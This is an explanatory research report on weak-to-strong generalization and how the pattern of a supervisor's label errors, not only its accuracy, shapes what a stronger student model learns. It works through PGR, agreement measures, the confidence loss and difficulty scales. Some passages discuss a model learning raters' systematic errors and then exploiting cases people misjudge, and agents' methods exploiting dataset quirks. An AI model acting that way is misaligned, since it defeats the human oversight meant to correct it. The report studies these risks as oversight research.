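# Measuring the structure of a supervisor's errors beyond overall accuracy

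## What overall accuracy leaves out

In machine learning, a supervisor is the person or model whose labels another model, the student, learns from. A label is an answer attached to an example, such as "positive" for a review or "contains a mistake" for a proof. Researchers usually rate a supervisor by its accuracy, the share of its labels that match a set of clean labels, which they assume are correct. A supervisor's error structure is how its mistakes are distributed across the examples. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can have very different error structures.

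The structure of a supervisor's errors matters when the student is more capable than the supervisor. If the student could already answer a question, a wrong label may have no effect, or the student may learn the mistake, depending partly on the kind of mistake. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found that sets of labels with identical accuracy trained students of very different quality. Much of the later work uses their experimental design.

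### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI started from a worry about human feedback. Developers steer AI assistants largely by having people rate outputs and training the model towards what the raters prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. But someone who receives a million lines of intricate code from a model cannot reliably judge whether the code does what she asked or is safe to run. Her ratings will contain errors, and the model will learn from them.

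In 2023 nobody could test this directly, for want of a broadly superhuman model. Earlier research had mostly either stayed with theory and toy problems or studied people supervising the models of the day, which did not pose the same difficulty. The OpenAI team put a small model in the person's place and a large model in the place of the superhuman one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on clean labels, so that it becomes the supervisor. Have it label a fresh set of items.
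2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model, from the same starting point, on clean labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a rough estimate of how well the large model can do the task when the labels do not hold it back.

In the first step, the supervisor has to label examples it wasn't trained on, because its answers on its own training examples would partly repeat the clean labels and hide its weaknesses. For their language tasks, the team therefore split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and collected its labels on the other. They also converted all 22 of these datasets into yes/no form, splitting each multiple-choice question into several questions that each asked whether one candidate answer was right. They kept the numbers of Yes and No answers roughly equal, so that guessing scores 50%.

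The student is not guaranteed to do better than its supervisor. Training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning would end in perfect imitation. The student could still do better because of its pretraining. A model that can write complicated code has presumably also learned something about whether code follows an instruction, so the labels only need to draw out that ability.

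### Why small models take the place of people

Researchers substitute a weak model for human supervisors partly for practical reasons. Any two models will do if one is clearly stronger, so researchers can vary the gap between them and don't need the most expensive systems. They also don't have to recruit human labellers or wait for them. The design works on any task with clean labels, which are needed to measure how much the student gained. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still uses this arrangement and describes the weak model as standing in for humans.

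It is much less clear whether a small model is a good stand-in for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues name two differences that could make the results look better than they should. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing, so they could reproduce a human supervisor's judgements, including the mistakes. Today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting what a small model would say, so they may avoid the small model's errors for a reason that will not hold for human errors. Second, pretraining data already contains a good deal of human-level work on the tasks in question. It may be easier to get a model to show an ability that people demonstrate in its training data than one that no person has.

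The first worry is partly about error structure. The paper states that small models may make different types of errors than people will make when they supervise superhuman systems, and it suggests having children of about ten supervise the strongest models as a check.

There is some evidence that labels from people and labels from models affect a student differently even when the usual error counts match. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok, some trained on human labels and some on labels from language models. The average ratio of false alarms to missed cases was nearly the same with one GPT-based annotator (2.15 to 1) as with human annotators (2.13 to 1). But the classifiers trained on that annotator's labels tended to be more confident in their errors. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.90, depending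 on the classifier, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. This is only indirect evidence about weak supervision, because the students were text encoders rather than models stronger than their annotators, and the comparison covers the students' errors rather than the labellers'.

### Performance gap recovered

To score a student, Burns and colleagues combine the three accuracies from their procedure into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR). It is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

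$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on test items with clean labels. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

In one of their side experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled ImageNet photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a simple linear classifier on top of the representations of a newer network, DINO ResNet-50, which had learned from images without any labels. The student reached 60.7% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on clean labels. It therefore gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 58%.

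In the same experiment, a larger DINO network trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, higher than the earlier 60.7%, yet its PGR was only 41.5% because the ceiling had risen to 74.9%. PGR measures how much of a particular student's potential was realized, so it can't be used to rank students from different pairs by performance.

PGR also does not account for what the strong model could do before fine-tuning. On the chess puzzles that Burns and colleagues used, students of very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Such a student still has a positive PGR if it beats its supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) covers a related gap with the outperforming ratio, which compares the student with the same strong model trained on a limited set of clean labels. If the ratio is below 1, the researcher would have done better to train on the clean labels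 directly. PGR can also be negative, which happens when a student does worse than its supervisor. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports a case where GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from its weak supervisors.

Results vary a lot with the task. With plain fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues often recovered more than half of the gap on language benchmarks with their largest students, but only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Changing the method can shift PGR even more. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the Anthropic study, that two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on one pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 on the same pair in five days. When the team tried one of the agents' best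 methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The team suspects it didn't draw out enough of the larger model's knowledge, and adds that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models. A PGR depends on the supervisor, student, dataset and training method together, so attributing it to any one of them is risky.

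The main limitation of PGR for this report is that accuracy is the only property of the supervisor in its formula. When two equally accurate supervisors produce students with different PGRs, nothing in the formula can explain the difference.

### The error indicator

An explanation has to start from the individual items. For each item $i$ in a set of $n$, let $e_i = 1$ if the supervisor's label is wrong and $e_i = 0$ if it is right. This is the error indicator, and its average is the error rate:

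$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

Overall accuracy determines how many errors a supervisor makes, but not which items it gets wrong. A supervisor with 80% accuracy on 1,000 items makes 200 errors, and those errors could fall on the items in roughly $10^{216}$ different ways.

Researchers were recording errors item by item before the work on weak supervision. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) recorded whether image-recognition networks and people were right on each picture, to find out whether they recognise objects in the same way. They were inspired by David Green, who argued that psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, should predict responses to single stimuli as well as averages. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of two language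 models that are each right half the time but fail on completely different questions.

The indicator loses some information. If a question has four options, two supervisors can both be wrong but choose different answers, and the indicator doesn't record which answer each chose. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so anyone with the clean labels and the indicator can reconstruct every label the supervisor gave. In both cases, the indicator omits the supervisor's confidence. Burns and colleagues trained their students for the language tasks on the supervisor's probabilities, so wrong labels at 51% and 99% affected the student by different amounts, but the indicator records both as 1. The indicator also requires clean labels, which won't exist for the superhuman tasks that motivate the research.

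There are five kinds of question to put to the ones and zeros, and a different family of measures goes with each:

- Do the ones fall mostly on difficult items?
- Does the chance of a 1 depend only on the item's true class (here Yes or No), or also on the individual item?
- Can someone who sees the input, but not the correct answer, predict where the ones will be?
- Do two supervisors have their ones on the same items more often than their accuracies would produce by chance?
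- Can the student learn the pattern that the ones make?

The last of these can't be answered from the indicator alone, because the answer depends on the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds its theory on this point. A student learns the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the same supervisor's value can vary greatly between students.

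### Two invented supervisors

An example with round numbers makes the measures easier to compare. Two supervisors label the same 1,000 yes/no questions. The true answer is Yes for half of them and No for the other half, and half of each are easy and half are hard, which makes four groups of 250. Both supervisors make 200 mistakes. The scattered supervisor makes 50 in each group, while the patterned supervisor makes all 200 on the hard questions whose answer is No.

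| True answer | Difficulty | Questions | Errors of the scattered supervisor | Errors of the patterned supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | easy | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| Yes | hard | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| No | easy | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| No | hard | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

Both supervisors are wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, so both have an accuracy of 80%. These counts are invented for illustration. If each question asks whether a piece of work is correct, the patterned supervisor resembles a familiar kind of reviewer, who judges easy work perfectly, never rejects good work, and approves most of the bad work that is hard to check.

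The groups in the table are equal in size so that a hard question is no more likely than an easy one to have the answer Yes. Wen and colleagues likewise balanced the True and False labels at every difficulty level of their coding questions, because otherwise a model could have guessed the label from the difficulty alone. If a supervisor labels hard questions Yes more often than easy ones, the difference can only come from its errors.

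## Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

Appendix E of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, December 2023) provides evidence that equally accurate labels can train very different students. The supervisor's errors in the rest of the paper come from a small model, but in this appendix Burns and colleagues construct the errors themselves. They hold the number of wrong labels fixed, change which labels are wrong, and train strong models from the GPT-4 family on each version.

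They expected the outcome to depend on the student as well as the supervisor. They expected that if two strong models were equally good at a task, the one much better at imitating the labels would do worse after plain fine-tuning.

For each dataset, the team flipped enough of the clean labels to match a small model's error rate. If the small model got 20% of the items wrong, every other set of labels was also wrong on 20%.

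| Set of labels | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | The ones the small model gets wrong |
| Random | Items picked at random |
| Longest prompt | The items with the most characters |
| Shortest prompt | The items with the fewest characters |
| Strong model unconfident | The items on which the ceiling model is least sure |
| Strong model confidently correct | The items the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence |

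In the longest-prompt set, each label is correct unless the text is long, in which case it is flipped. A language model that can already answer correctly only has to detect length to reproduce every label. Random flips follow no rule, so a student can memorise them for particular training items but cannot apply what it memorised to new ones. The two sets based on the ceiling model use information that no real supervisor has. One places the errors where the strong model's knowledge is least certain, and the other where it is most certain.

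PGR varied widely between the six sets, although all had the same error rate. Students generalised well from labels with random flips. Burns and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because it is trivial to pick an error structure that generalises well, and because random noise is very unlike the errors they care about, those that people would make when supervising superhuman models.

In the paper's language tasks, the small model's labels are probabilities, whereas a flipped clean label is presumably a plain Yes or No. Some of the difference between the small model and the five artificial labellers could therefore come from the form of the labels. Comparisons among the artificial sets don't have this problem.

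### How much the student copies

A PGR measures how well the student performs after training, but not whether it copied its supervisor's mistakes. To check this, Burns and colleagues measure student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. They also compute it separately for the items the supervisor got right and those it got wrong.

On yes/no questions these numbers determine the student's accuracy. Let $p$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $c$ the student's agreement with the supervisor's correct answers and $w$ its agreement with the supervisor's wrong answers. Then

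$$\text{agreement} = p\,c + (1-p)\,w$$

$$A_{\text{student}} = p\,c + (1-p)(1-w)$$

The second formula holds because a student that departs from a wrong yes/no answer must be right. Subtracting $p$ from it gives the student's gain over its supervisor:

$$A_{\text{student}} - p = (1-p)(1-w) - p\,(1-c)$$

This is the share of items on which the student corrects the supervisor, minus the share on which it spoils a correct answer.

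The invented pair of supervisors shows how far these numbers can differ. Suppose the student can tell the four groups of questions apart and learns the answer the supervisor gave more often in each group. Suppose also that the test questions have the same make-up as the 1,000 training questions.

The scattered supervisor is right on 200 of the 250 questions in every group, so the correct answer is the most common label in each group and the student gets every question right. The patterned supervisor answers Yes to 200 of the 250 hard questions whose answer is No, so Yes is the most common label in that group and the student answers Yes to all 250.

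| | Student of the scattered supervisor | Student of the patterned supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Agreement with the supervisor, all questions | 80% | 95% |
| Agreement where the supervisor is right | 100% | 93.75% |
| Agreement where the supervisor is wrong | 0% | 100% |
| PGR, if the ceiling is 100% | 1 | −0.25 |

The student that agrees more with its supervisor is the less accurate one. Its accuracy falls below the supervisor's 80% because it always makes a mistake that the supervisor makes often, including on the 50 hard questions that the supervisor answered correctly.

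In real training runs the overall figure can already be a warning. A student cannot agree with more than all of the correct answers, so whenever agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must be repeating some wrong ones. The share it repeats is at least

$$w \geq \frac{\text{agreement} - p}{1-p}$$

For example, if the supervisor is 80% accurate and the student agrees with it 88% of the time, the student repeats at least 40% of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This held for the language tasks, chess and predicting which chatbot reply people prefer.

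They also found, unexpectedly, that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although the larger ones had more capacity to fit the labels and the team did not stop their training early. The team suggests that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when data is limited.

A student can repeat a supervisor's error without having copied it, because a strong model trained only on clean labels would still get some items wrong, including some that the weak model also got wrong. Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate, and its student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student is wrong on 30% of items, and on 24% of items it repeats a wrong answer. If the same strong model trained on clean labels would also have given a quarter of the supervisor's wrong answers, then 10 of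 those 24 percentage points are mistakes it would have made anyway, and the other 14 come from the labels.

Burns and colleagues plot agreement for plain fine-tuning and for one improved method, but not for the ceiling model, so the trend with size is ambiguous. Larger students may agree less with the supervisor's errors because they are less prone to imitate the supervisor, or because they get more answers right on their own and so make fewer mistakes that could match the supervisor's.

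### Learning the task first and the errors later

Agreement also changes during training. When the gap between student and supervisor on the reply-preference task was large, accuracy on clean labels often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the training data once. When the gap was small, accuracy typically kept rising. The student had seen each item at most once when accuracy fell, so memorisation of particular items, the usual explanation for such a fall, cannot fully explain it. Burns and colleagues conclude that the student was learning the supervisor's errors as a pattern.

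To measure the damage, the team stopped training when accuracy on clean test labels was highest. A real developer would not have those labels, so they present this only as a diagnosis. PGR improved by about 5 percentage points on the preference task. On the language tasks, it was 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than when they used the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop. These gains may be slightly too large, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be above the true value.

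The six sets of labels also differed in how the student's generalisation changed during training. With the small model's labels, the student often generalised well early on and then learned the errors. With the longest-prompt labels, it learned the errors much faster. With random flips, generalisation often improved throughout training because there was no pattern of errors to learn.

EleutherAI's interpretability team explains weak-to-strong training in Bayesian terms. Because of pretraining, the student starts out favouring the true answer. But the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, so enough of them can outweigh the student's initial belief.

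This can happen quickly with the patterned supervisor. Suppose the student considers two hypotheses about the hard questions whose answer is No. Either the supervisor is usually right on them and writes Yes 20% of the time, or it is usually wrong and writes Yes 80% of the time. Suppose also that the student starts out thinking the first hypothesis is a thousand times more likely. Each Yes label multiplies the odds of the second by four, and each No label divides them by four. Five more Yes labels than No labels are therefore enough to overturn the starting belief, since $4^5 = 1{,}024$. The supervisor writes Yes on four out of five of these questions, so on average the lead reaches five after about eight of them, or about 33 questions of all kinds. The scattered supervisor's labels on the same questions would instead favor the first hypothesis. A neural network does not carry out this calculation,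 but the example shows why more labels from the same supervisor can make a student worse.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives similar advice based on theory. It derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's classification error and concludes that the strong model should not train for too long, because it would overfit the weak supervision. It is hard to know when to stop, because only the supervisor's labels are available in practice. In the OpenAI experiments, the gap between stopping on clean labels and stopping on the supervisor's labels was 10 points of PGR.

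### Errors the student can reproduce exactly

The six sets of labels differ in how easy their errors are to imitate, but nobody knows exactly how hard each set's errors are for a large language model to imitate. Burns and colleagues therefore built a smaller experiment in which they could set that difficulty themselves.

The experiment ran SciQ, a dataset of science questions, through a GPT-4-family model of intermediate size and recorded the model's internal representation of each question, a list of $d$ numbers. The supervisors and the student were linear classifiers, called linear probes, trained on those numbers. A supervisor could use only the first $k$ numbers, while the student could use more. The supervisors trained on 10,000 items with clean labels and then labelled the remaining 13,000 for the student.

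A student in this set-up can always copy its supervisor perfectly. It has access to every number the supervisor used, so it only has to set its weights on the extra numbers to zero. The team compared three kinds of labels:

- **Labels from the restricted probe.** The student did not improve substantially on its supervisor. Its agreement with the supervisor was well above the supervisor's accuracy, so it was repeating errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the data was finite and the training included a mild penalty on large weights.
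- **Random flips at the same accuracy.** The student became substantially more accurate than the labels it had trained on.
- **A mixture.** The team took the labels of a probe that used 300 numbers and added various amounts of random noise. The student came close to the accuracy of the 300-number probe.

The mixture is the most informative of the three. The student removed the random part of the errors and kept the part that a simple rule could reproduce. If real supervisors make both kinds of mistake, their overall accuracy is a poor predictor of the student's, because a mistake of either kind lowers it by the same amount.

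If so, a developer can't remove the effect of a supervisor's systematic errors by adding random noise to its labels. Burns and colleagues tried this with their full-size models. After they added the noise to the weak labels, the strong models reproduced those labels less well, especially early in training, but did not end up performing better.

The linear experiment leaves out much of what makes weak-to-strong training interesting. The student's only advantage is a longer feature vector from the same model, so it lacks the strong prior about the right answers that a large pretrained model starts with. The experiment is good evidence that simple errors can pass to a student intact, but weaker evidence about how often they do when the student has such a prior.

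### The confidence loss and trivial imitation

Burns and colleagues also looked for a training method that would make the student less inclined to copy. The most successful one on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own current answer. For a yes/no question $x$, the student trains towards the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat{f}(x)$$

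where $f_w(x)$ is the probability of Yes according to the supervisor and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The team sets the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as Yes, which suits datasets with equal numbers of Yes and No answers.

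Suppose the patterned supervisor labels a hard question Yes with full confidence, so $f_w = 1$, while the student leans towards the correct answer, No, so $\hat{f} = 0$. At the start of training the target is 1, and the student learns the error. When $\alpha$ passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, the target drops below 0.5 and the loss starts to favour No. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25. The method therefore relies on the student still leaning towards No when $\alpha$ passes 0.5. If the student has already learned the supervisor's error by then, the confidence loss strengthens it.

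With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. In a handful of settings, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it was trained on. The loss also made early stopping less important. For large gaps between supervisor and student, using clean labels instead of the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop added about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 for plain fine-tuning.

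The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small. EleutherAI's replication, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 learned from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, also found no clear benefit. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the gain was too small and uneven to be statistically significant ($p = 0.135$ on a one-sided paired t-test). EleutherAI estimates that the loss also had little effect in OpenAI's experiments at the same model sizes.

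The last experiment in Appendix E tests an extreme case of imitation. The team added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, as either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", followed by a question asking what the model thinks. The student could then reproduce the supervisor's labels by reading the verdict and ignoring the task.

| | Average PGR, ordinary prompts | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in the prompt |
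|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The student recovered almost nothing with plain fine-tuning. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the average gain was small compared with its spread.

Burns and colleagues meant this as an extreme test of their worry that future models will find human errors easy to copy. The prompt contains the supervisor's answer, whereas a real system would have to predict its raters' answers with a learned model of human judgement, which would be imperfect. The experiment is therefore at the bad end of the range, and nobody knows where in that range human supervision of a superhuman model would fall.

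How well the confidence loss works also depends on what the student learned in pretraining. If a strong model tends to make the same errors as its supervisor on some class of questions, perhaps because it learned the same misconception from human writing, training it toward its own answers won't correct those errors.

### Does robustness to random noise answer the worry?

The worry about imitation is older than these experiments. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online forum discussion, discusses the version in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, which gives his reasons for expecting advanced AI to be fatal. Yudkowsky writes in item 20 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn the errors too, and a system that then maximises the learned reward will seek out cases that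 people rate wrongly.

The best-known reply comes from *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue. Simplicia, the more optimistic of its two characters, points out that neural networks can learn from data in which wrong labels vastly outnumber right ones. She asks why biased human ratings would cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss of performance.

She is relying on an experiment in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which added randomly labelled images to image datasets while keeping the original, correctly labelled ones. With 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one, a network still reached over 90% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, a network reached over 85% with 10 randomly labelled images for every clean one.

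The reason is that random labels cancel out. On MNIST a random label is right one time in ten by chance. If there are 20 random labels for each clean one, about 14% of all labels for a given digit are correct, while each of the nine wrong digits gets only about 9.5%. The correct answer has a small lead, and averaging over many examples exposes it. Rolnick and colleagues show this by writing the expected loss, for $\alpha$ random labels per clean label and $m$ classes (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in the confidence loss), as

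$$-\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\log \hat{y}_{\text{true}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{m(1+\alpha)}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \hat{y}_k$$

Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The second term, which comes from the noise, is smallest when all classes have equal probability, so it weakens the push towards the true class without favouring any wrong one.

The network needed more data as the proportion of random labels rose. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues add that clean labels always do better than the same number of noisy ones.

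They also tested structured noise, skewing the wrong labels towards particular digits, such as those a network most easily confuses with the correct one. There were 20 noisy labels per clean one, and a parameter $\delta$ set the strength of the skew. At $\delta = 0$ all wrong digits were equally likely, and at $\delta = 1$ the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the right one. Performance stayed close to that under uniform noise except near $\delta = 1$.

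This result partly supports both sides. Often labelling threes as eights is a regular error that is easy to describe, and it did little harm, so an error that is easy to describe is not necessarily dangerous. But the networks were safe only as long as the correct label stayed the most common one. Human errors can break this condition, because if most people get a certain kind of question wrong, the wrong answer is its most common label.

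The experiment by Rolnick and colleagues excludes this case because, in all the noise they used, the wrong label could depend on the true class but never on the individual image. The patterned supervisor shows why this matters. Of the 500 questions whose true answer is No, it labels 300 No and 200 Yes, so the correct label is still in the majority and the condition seems to hold. But all 200 of these errors fall among the 250 hard questions, and a student that can tell hard questions from easy ones will learn the wrong answer there. The correct label has to be the most common one within every group of items that the student can distinguish, and a more capable student can distinguish more groups.

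A network can also partly learn an error without losing accuracy. If 20% of the threes in its training data are labelled as eights, it will tend to give eight a probability of around 20% when shown a three, but it will still answer three, so its accuracy doesn't fall. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, however, developers train the assistant towards a higher score, so small systematic differences in the score matter even if they never change which of two replies ranks higher.

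Burns and colleagues' experiments come closer to the worry than the 2017 work does, since they include errors that depend on the individual item. Students copied the errors when they were easy to reproduce, but copied little when they were random. Larger students also repeated fewer of a small model's mistakes, which is fair evidence for optimism. The experiments don't test the second half of item 20, about maximising a learned reward, because the team trained models to predict preferences but didn't go on to maximise the learned reward. Neither set of experiments can settle whether human raters' errors are easier for a strong model to learn than the truth. Answering that would take human labels.

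### Later work and the missing human comparison

EleutherAI repeated the main experiment with models that anyone can download. It trained on 25 datasets, set aside four on which every model was nearly perfect, and found that students beat their supervisors on the other 21. It also tried to remove bad labels before training. It deleted the roughly 10% of the data whose labels disagreed most with a simple classifier on the strong model's representations, but the students did worse than with ordinary training. Relabelling the data with the student's own answers and training a fresh copy on those answers brought no consistent gain.

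Goel and colleagues tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of open models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks with the confidence-weighted loss. Both replications use whatever errors the small models happened to make and don't vary where the errors fall while holding accuracy fixed, so they don't check the main result of Appendix E.

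*Trust Functions* (2026) still describes the gap between students of weak supervisors and students trained on clean labels that the appendix tried to explain. Its remedy is to learn, from a model's internal activations, which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

No published study seems to train the same student on human labels and on a small model's labels matched for accuracy. Such an experiment would show most directly whether small models are a fair stand-in for people. The closest studies each lack part of this setup. For example, in the hate-speech comparison from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the students were not stronger than their annotators.

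*Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) compares dataset annotations with labels from other models for predicting where a person in an image is looking, but does not match the labels for accuracy. It does show how misleading it is to judge students by the labels they trained on. By that measure, a student of a vision-language model looked better than a student of the dataset's annotations, with an error of 0.172 compared with 0.210. Measured against the annotations, the vision-language model's student had an error of 0.325.

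A matched experiment would need a task that has clean labels but is hard enough that people make mistakes. Researchers would collect human labels, measure their accuracy, and train one copy of a strong model on them and another on a small model's labels of equal accuracy. If the copy trained on human labels repeated many more of its supervisor's errors than the other copy did, the published PGRs would overestimate the PGR under human supervision.

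One way to match the accuracies is to train small models of several sizes and use the one whose accuracy is closest to that of the human raters. This would be better than flipping labels at random in the more accurate set until the two are equal. A student removes random errors most easily, so the set with the added flips would have an unfair advantage.

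## Errors that concentrate on difficult items

Burns and colleagues built most of their artificial labels around rules that no real supervisor follows, such as getting every long text wrong. A more realistic supervisor does well on easy items and badly on hard ones, which they call a natural type of systematic error. If the student can tell which items are hard, it can learn this error just as it learned to flip the labels of long texts.

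### Error rate by difficulty

To see whether errors follow difficulty, a researcher sorts the items into difficulty bands and computes the supervisor's error rate in each. The slope is how much the error rate rises from one band to the next. The correlation between the error indicator $e_i$ and the difficulty $d_i$ puts the same relationship into one number:

$$r = \frac{\overline{e\,d} - \bar{e}\,\bar{d}}{s_e\,s_d}$$

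Bars mark averages over all items, and $s_e$ and $s_d$ are the standard deviations of $e$ and $d$. For the invented pair, $d$ is 0 for an easy question and 1 for a hard one.

| | Scattered supervisor | Patterned supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on easy questions | 20% | 0% |
| Error rate on hard questions | 20% | 40% |
| Slope | 0 points | 40 points |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.5 |

All the patterned supervisor's errors fall on hard questions, so the product $e\,d$ averages 0.2, which is the supervisor's error rate. The standard deviations of $e$ and $d$ are 0.4 and 0.5, so their correlation is $(0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.5)/(0.4 \times 0.5) = 0.5$.

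If half the questions are hard, a supervisor that is 80% accurate can reach a correlation of at most 0.5 between errors and difficulty, even when all its errors are on hard questions. For a supervisor that is 90% accurate, the maximum is 0.33. Error rates per difficulty band are therefore a fairer way to compare supervisors of different accuracy.

### Whose difficulty?

All these numbers depend on who or what rates the difficulty of the items. Burns and colleagues used three difficulty scales in Appendix C of their paper.

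The chess site Lichess treats each puzzle as a player's opponent and rates both with the Elo system, which chess uses to rank players. A puzzle's rating therefore reflects how hard people find it. The rating is an imperfect guide to difficulty in the experiment, because it covers the whole sequence of moves while the models only had to find the first one, and because puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models.

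Most language datasets have no such ratings, so the team trained models of increasing size on clean labels and tested them on items they had not seen. An item's difficulty is the size of the smallest model that gets it right and is followed only by larger models that also get it right. For example, if the smallest of four models is right, the second is wrong and the two largest are right, the item's difficulty is the size of the third model.

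The team showed GPT-4 pairs of questions, asked which was easier, and computed Elo scores from the answers. They compared these scores with human difficulty levels, where these existed, and with the confidence of weak models. The three measures aligned better on reasoning tasks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems with human difficulty levels from 1 to 5, than on some natural-language tasks, where they aligned little. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

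If the supervisor is one of the models that define the scale based on model size, any item it gets wrong has a difficulty above the supervisor's own size, so its errors follow difficulty by definition. A researcher can avoid this by leaving the supervisor out of the models that set the scale. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) similarly warns that a single model's errors reflect both the difficulty of an item and that model's own weaknesses.

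Pooling the answers of many language models does not give a reliable measure of how difficult items are for humans, however. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between language models' error rates on mathematics problems and human difficulty ratings. Fitting item response theory, which estimates item difficulty and test-taker ability together, to the answers of 35 models gave the same result. With only the 11 models from the Qwen family, the correlation fell to 0.28.

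Other tasks show similar gaps. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short answers, the agreement between human graders on an item did not reliably predict how well models graded it. Models are also poor judges of what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked them to estimate the difficulty of exam questions without data on how students had answered. Their estimates clustered towards the easy end, and larger models were not reliably better. The models also converged on a view of difficulty that differed from the human one, which is a reason to doubt that GPT-4's rankings can replace human ratings.

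Measuring difficulty on a different scale can hide most of an error pattern. Suppose a second scale also calls half of the 1,000 invented questions hard, but its correlation with the first is 0.34, as in the comparison of models and people. About 335 of the 500 hard questions are then hard on both scales. If the patterned supervisor's errors are related to the second scale only through the first, it errs on about 27% of the questions the second scale calls hard and 13% of those it calls easy. The correlation between errors and difficulty falls from 0.5 on the first scale to 0.17 on the second. A small model and a person could therefore each fail mainly on the items that are hard for them, but on largely different items.

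### Training on easy items only

When a supervisor fails on hard items, one option is to train only on the easy ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization. They tested it with clean labels, once with each difficulty scale.

For chess, they fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, and defined hard puzzles as those rated above 2000. Fine-tuning improved the models' average performance over all test puzzles, and often helped on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, well outside the training range. On the hard puzzles, though, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

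For the language tasks, the team used the scale based on model size. They kept the test set and the number of training items the same, so that only the difficulty of the training items varied. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder items, but for smaller models it fell again once the items became too hard to fit. Large models often did well even when trained only on easy items.

The team trained students on the easiest 30% or 50% of items, as ranked by GPT-4. In these preliminary results, accuracy rose more steeply with the student's size than in the main weak-to-strong experiments. The team warns that noise in the rankings may have helped, presumably because it left some hard items in the easy set.

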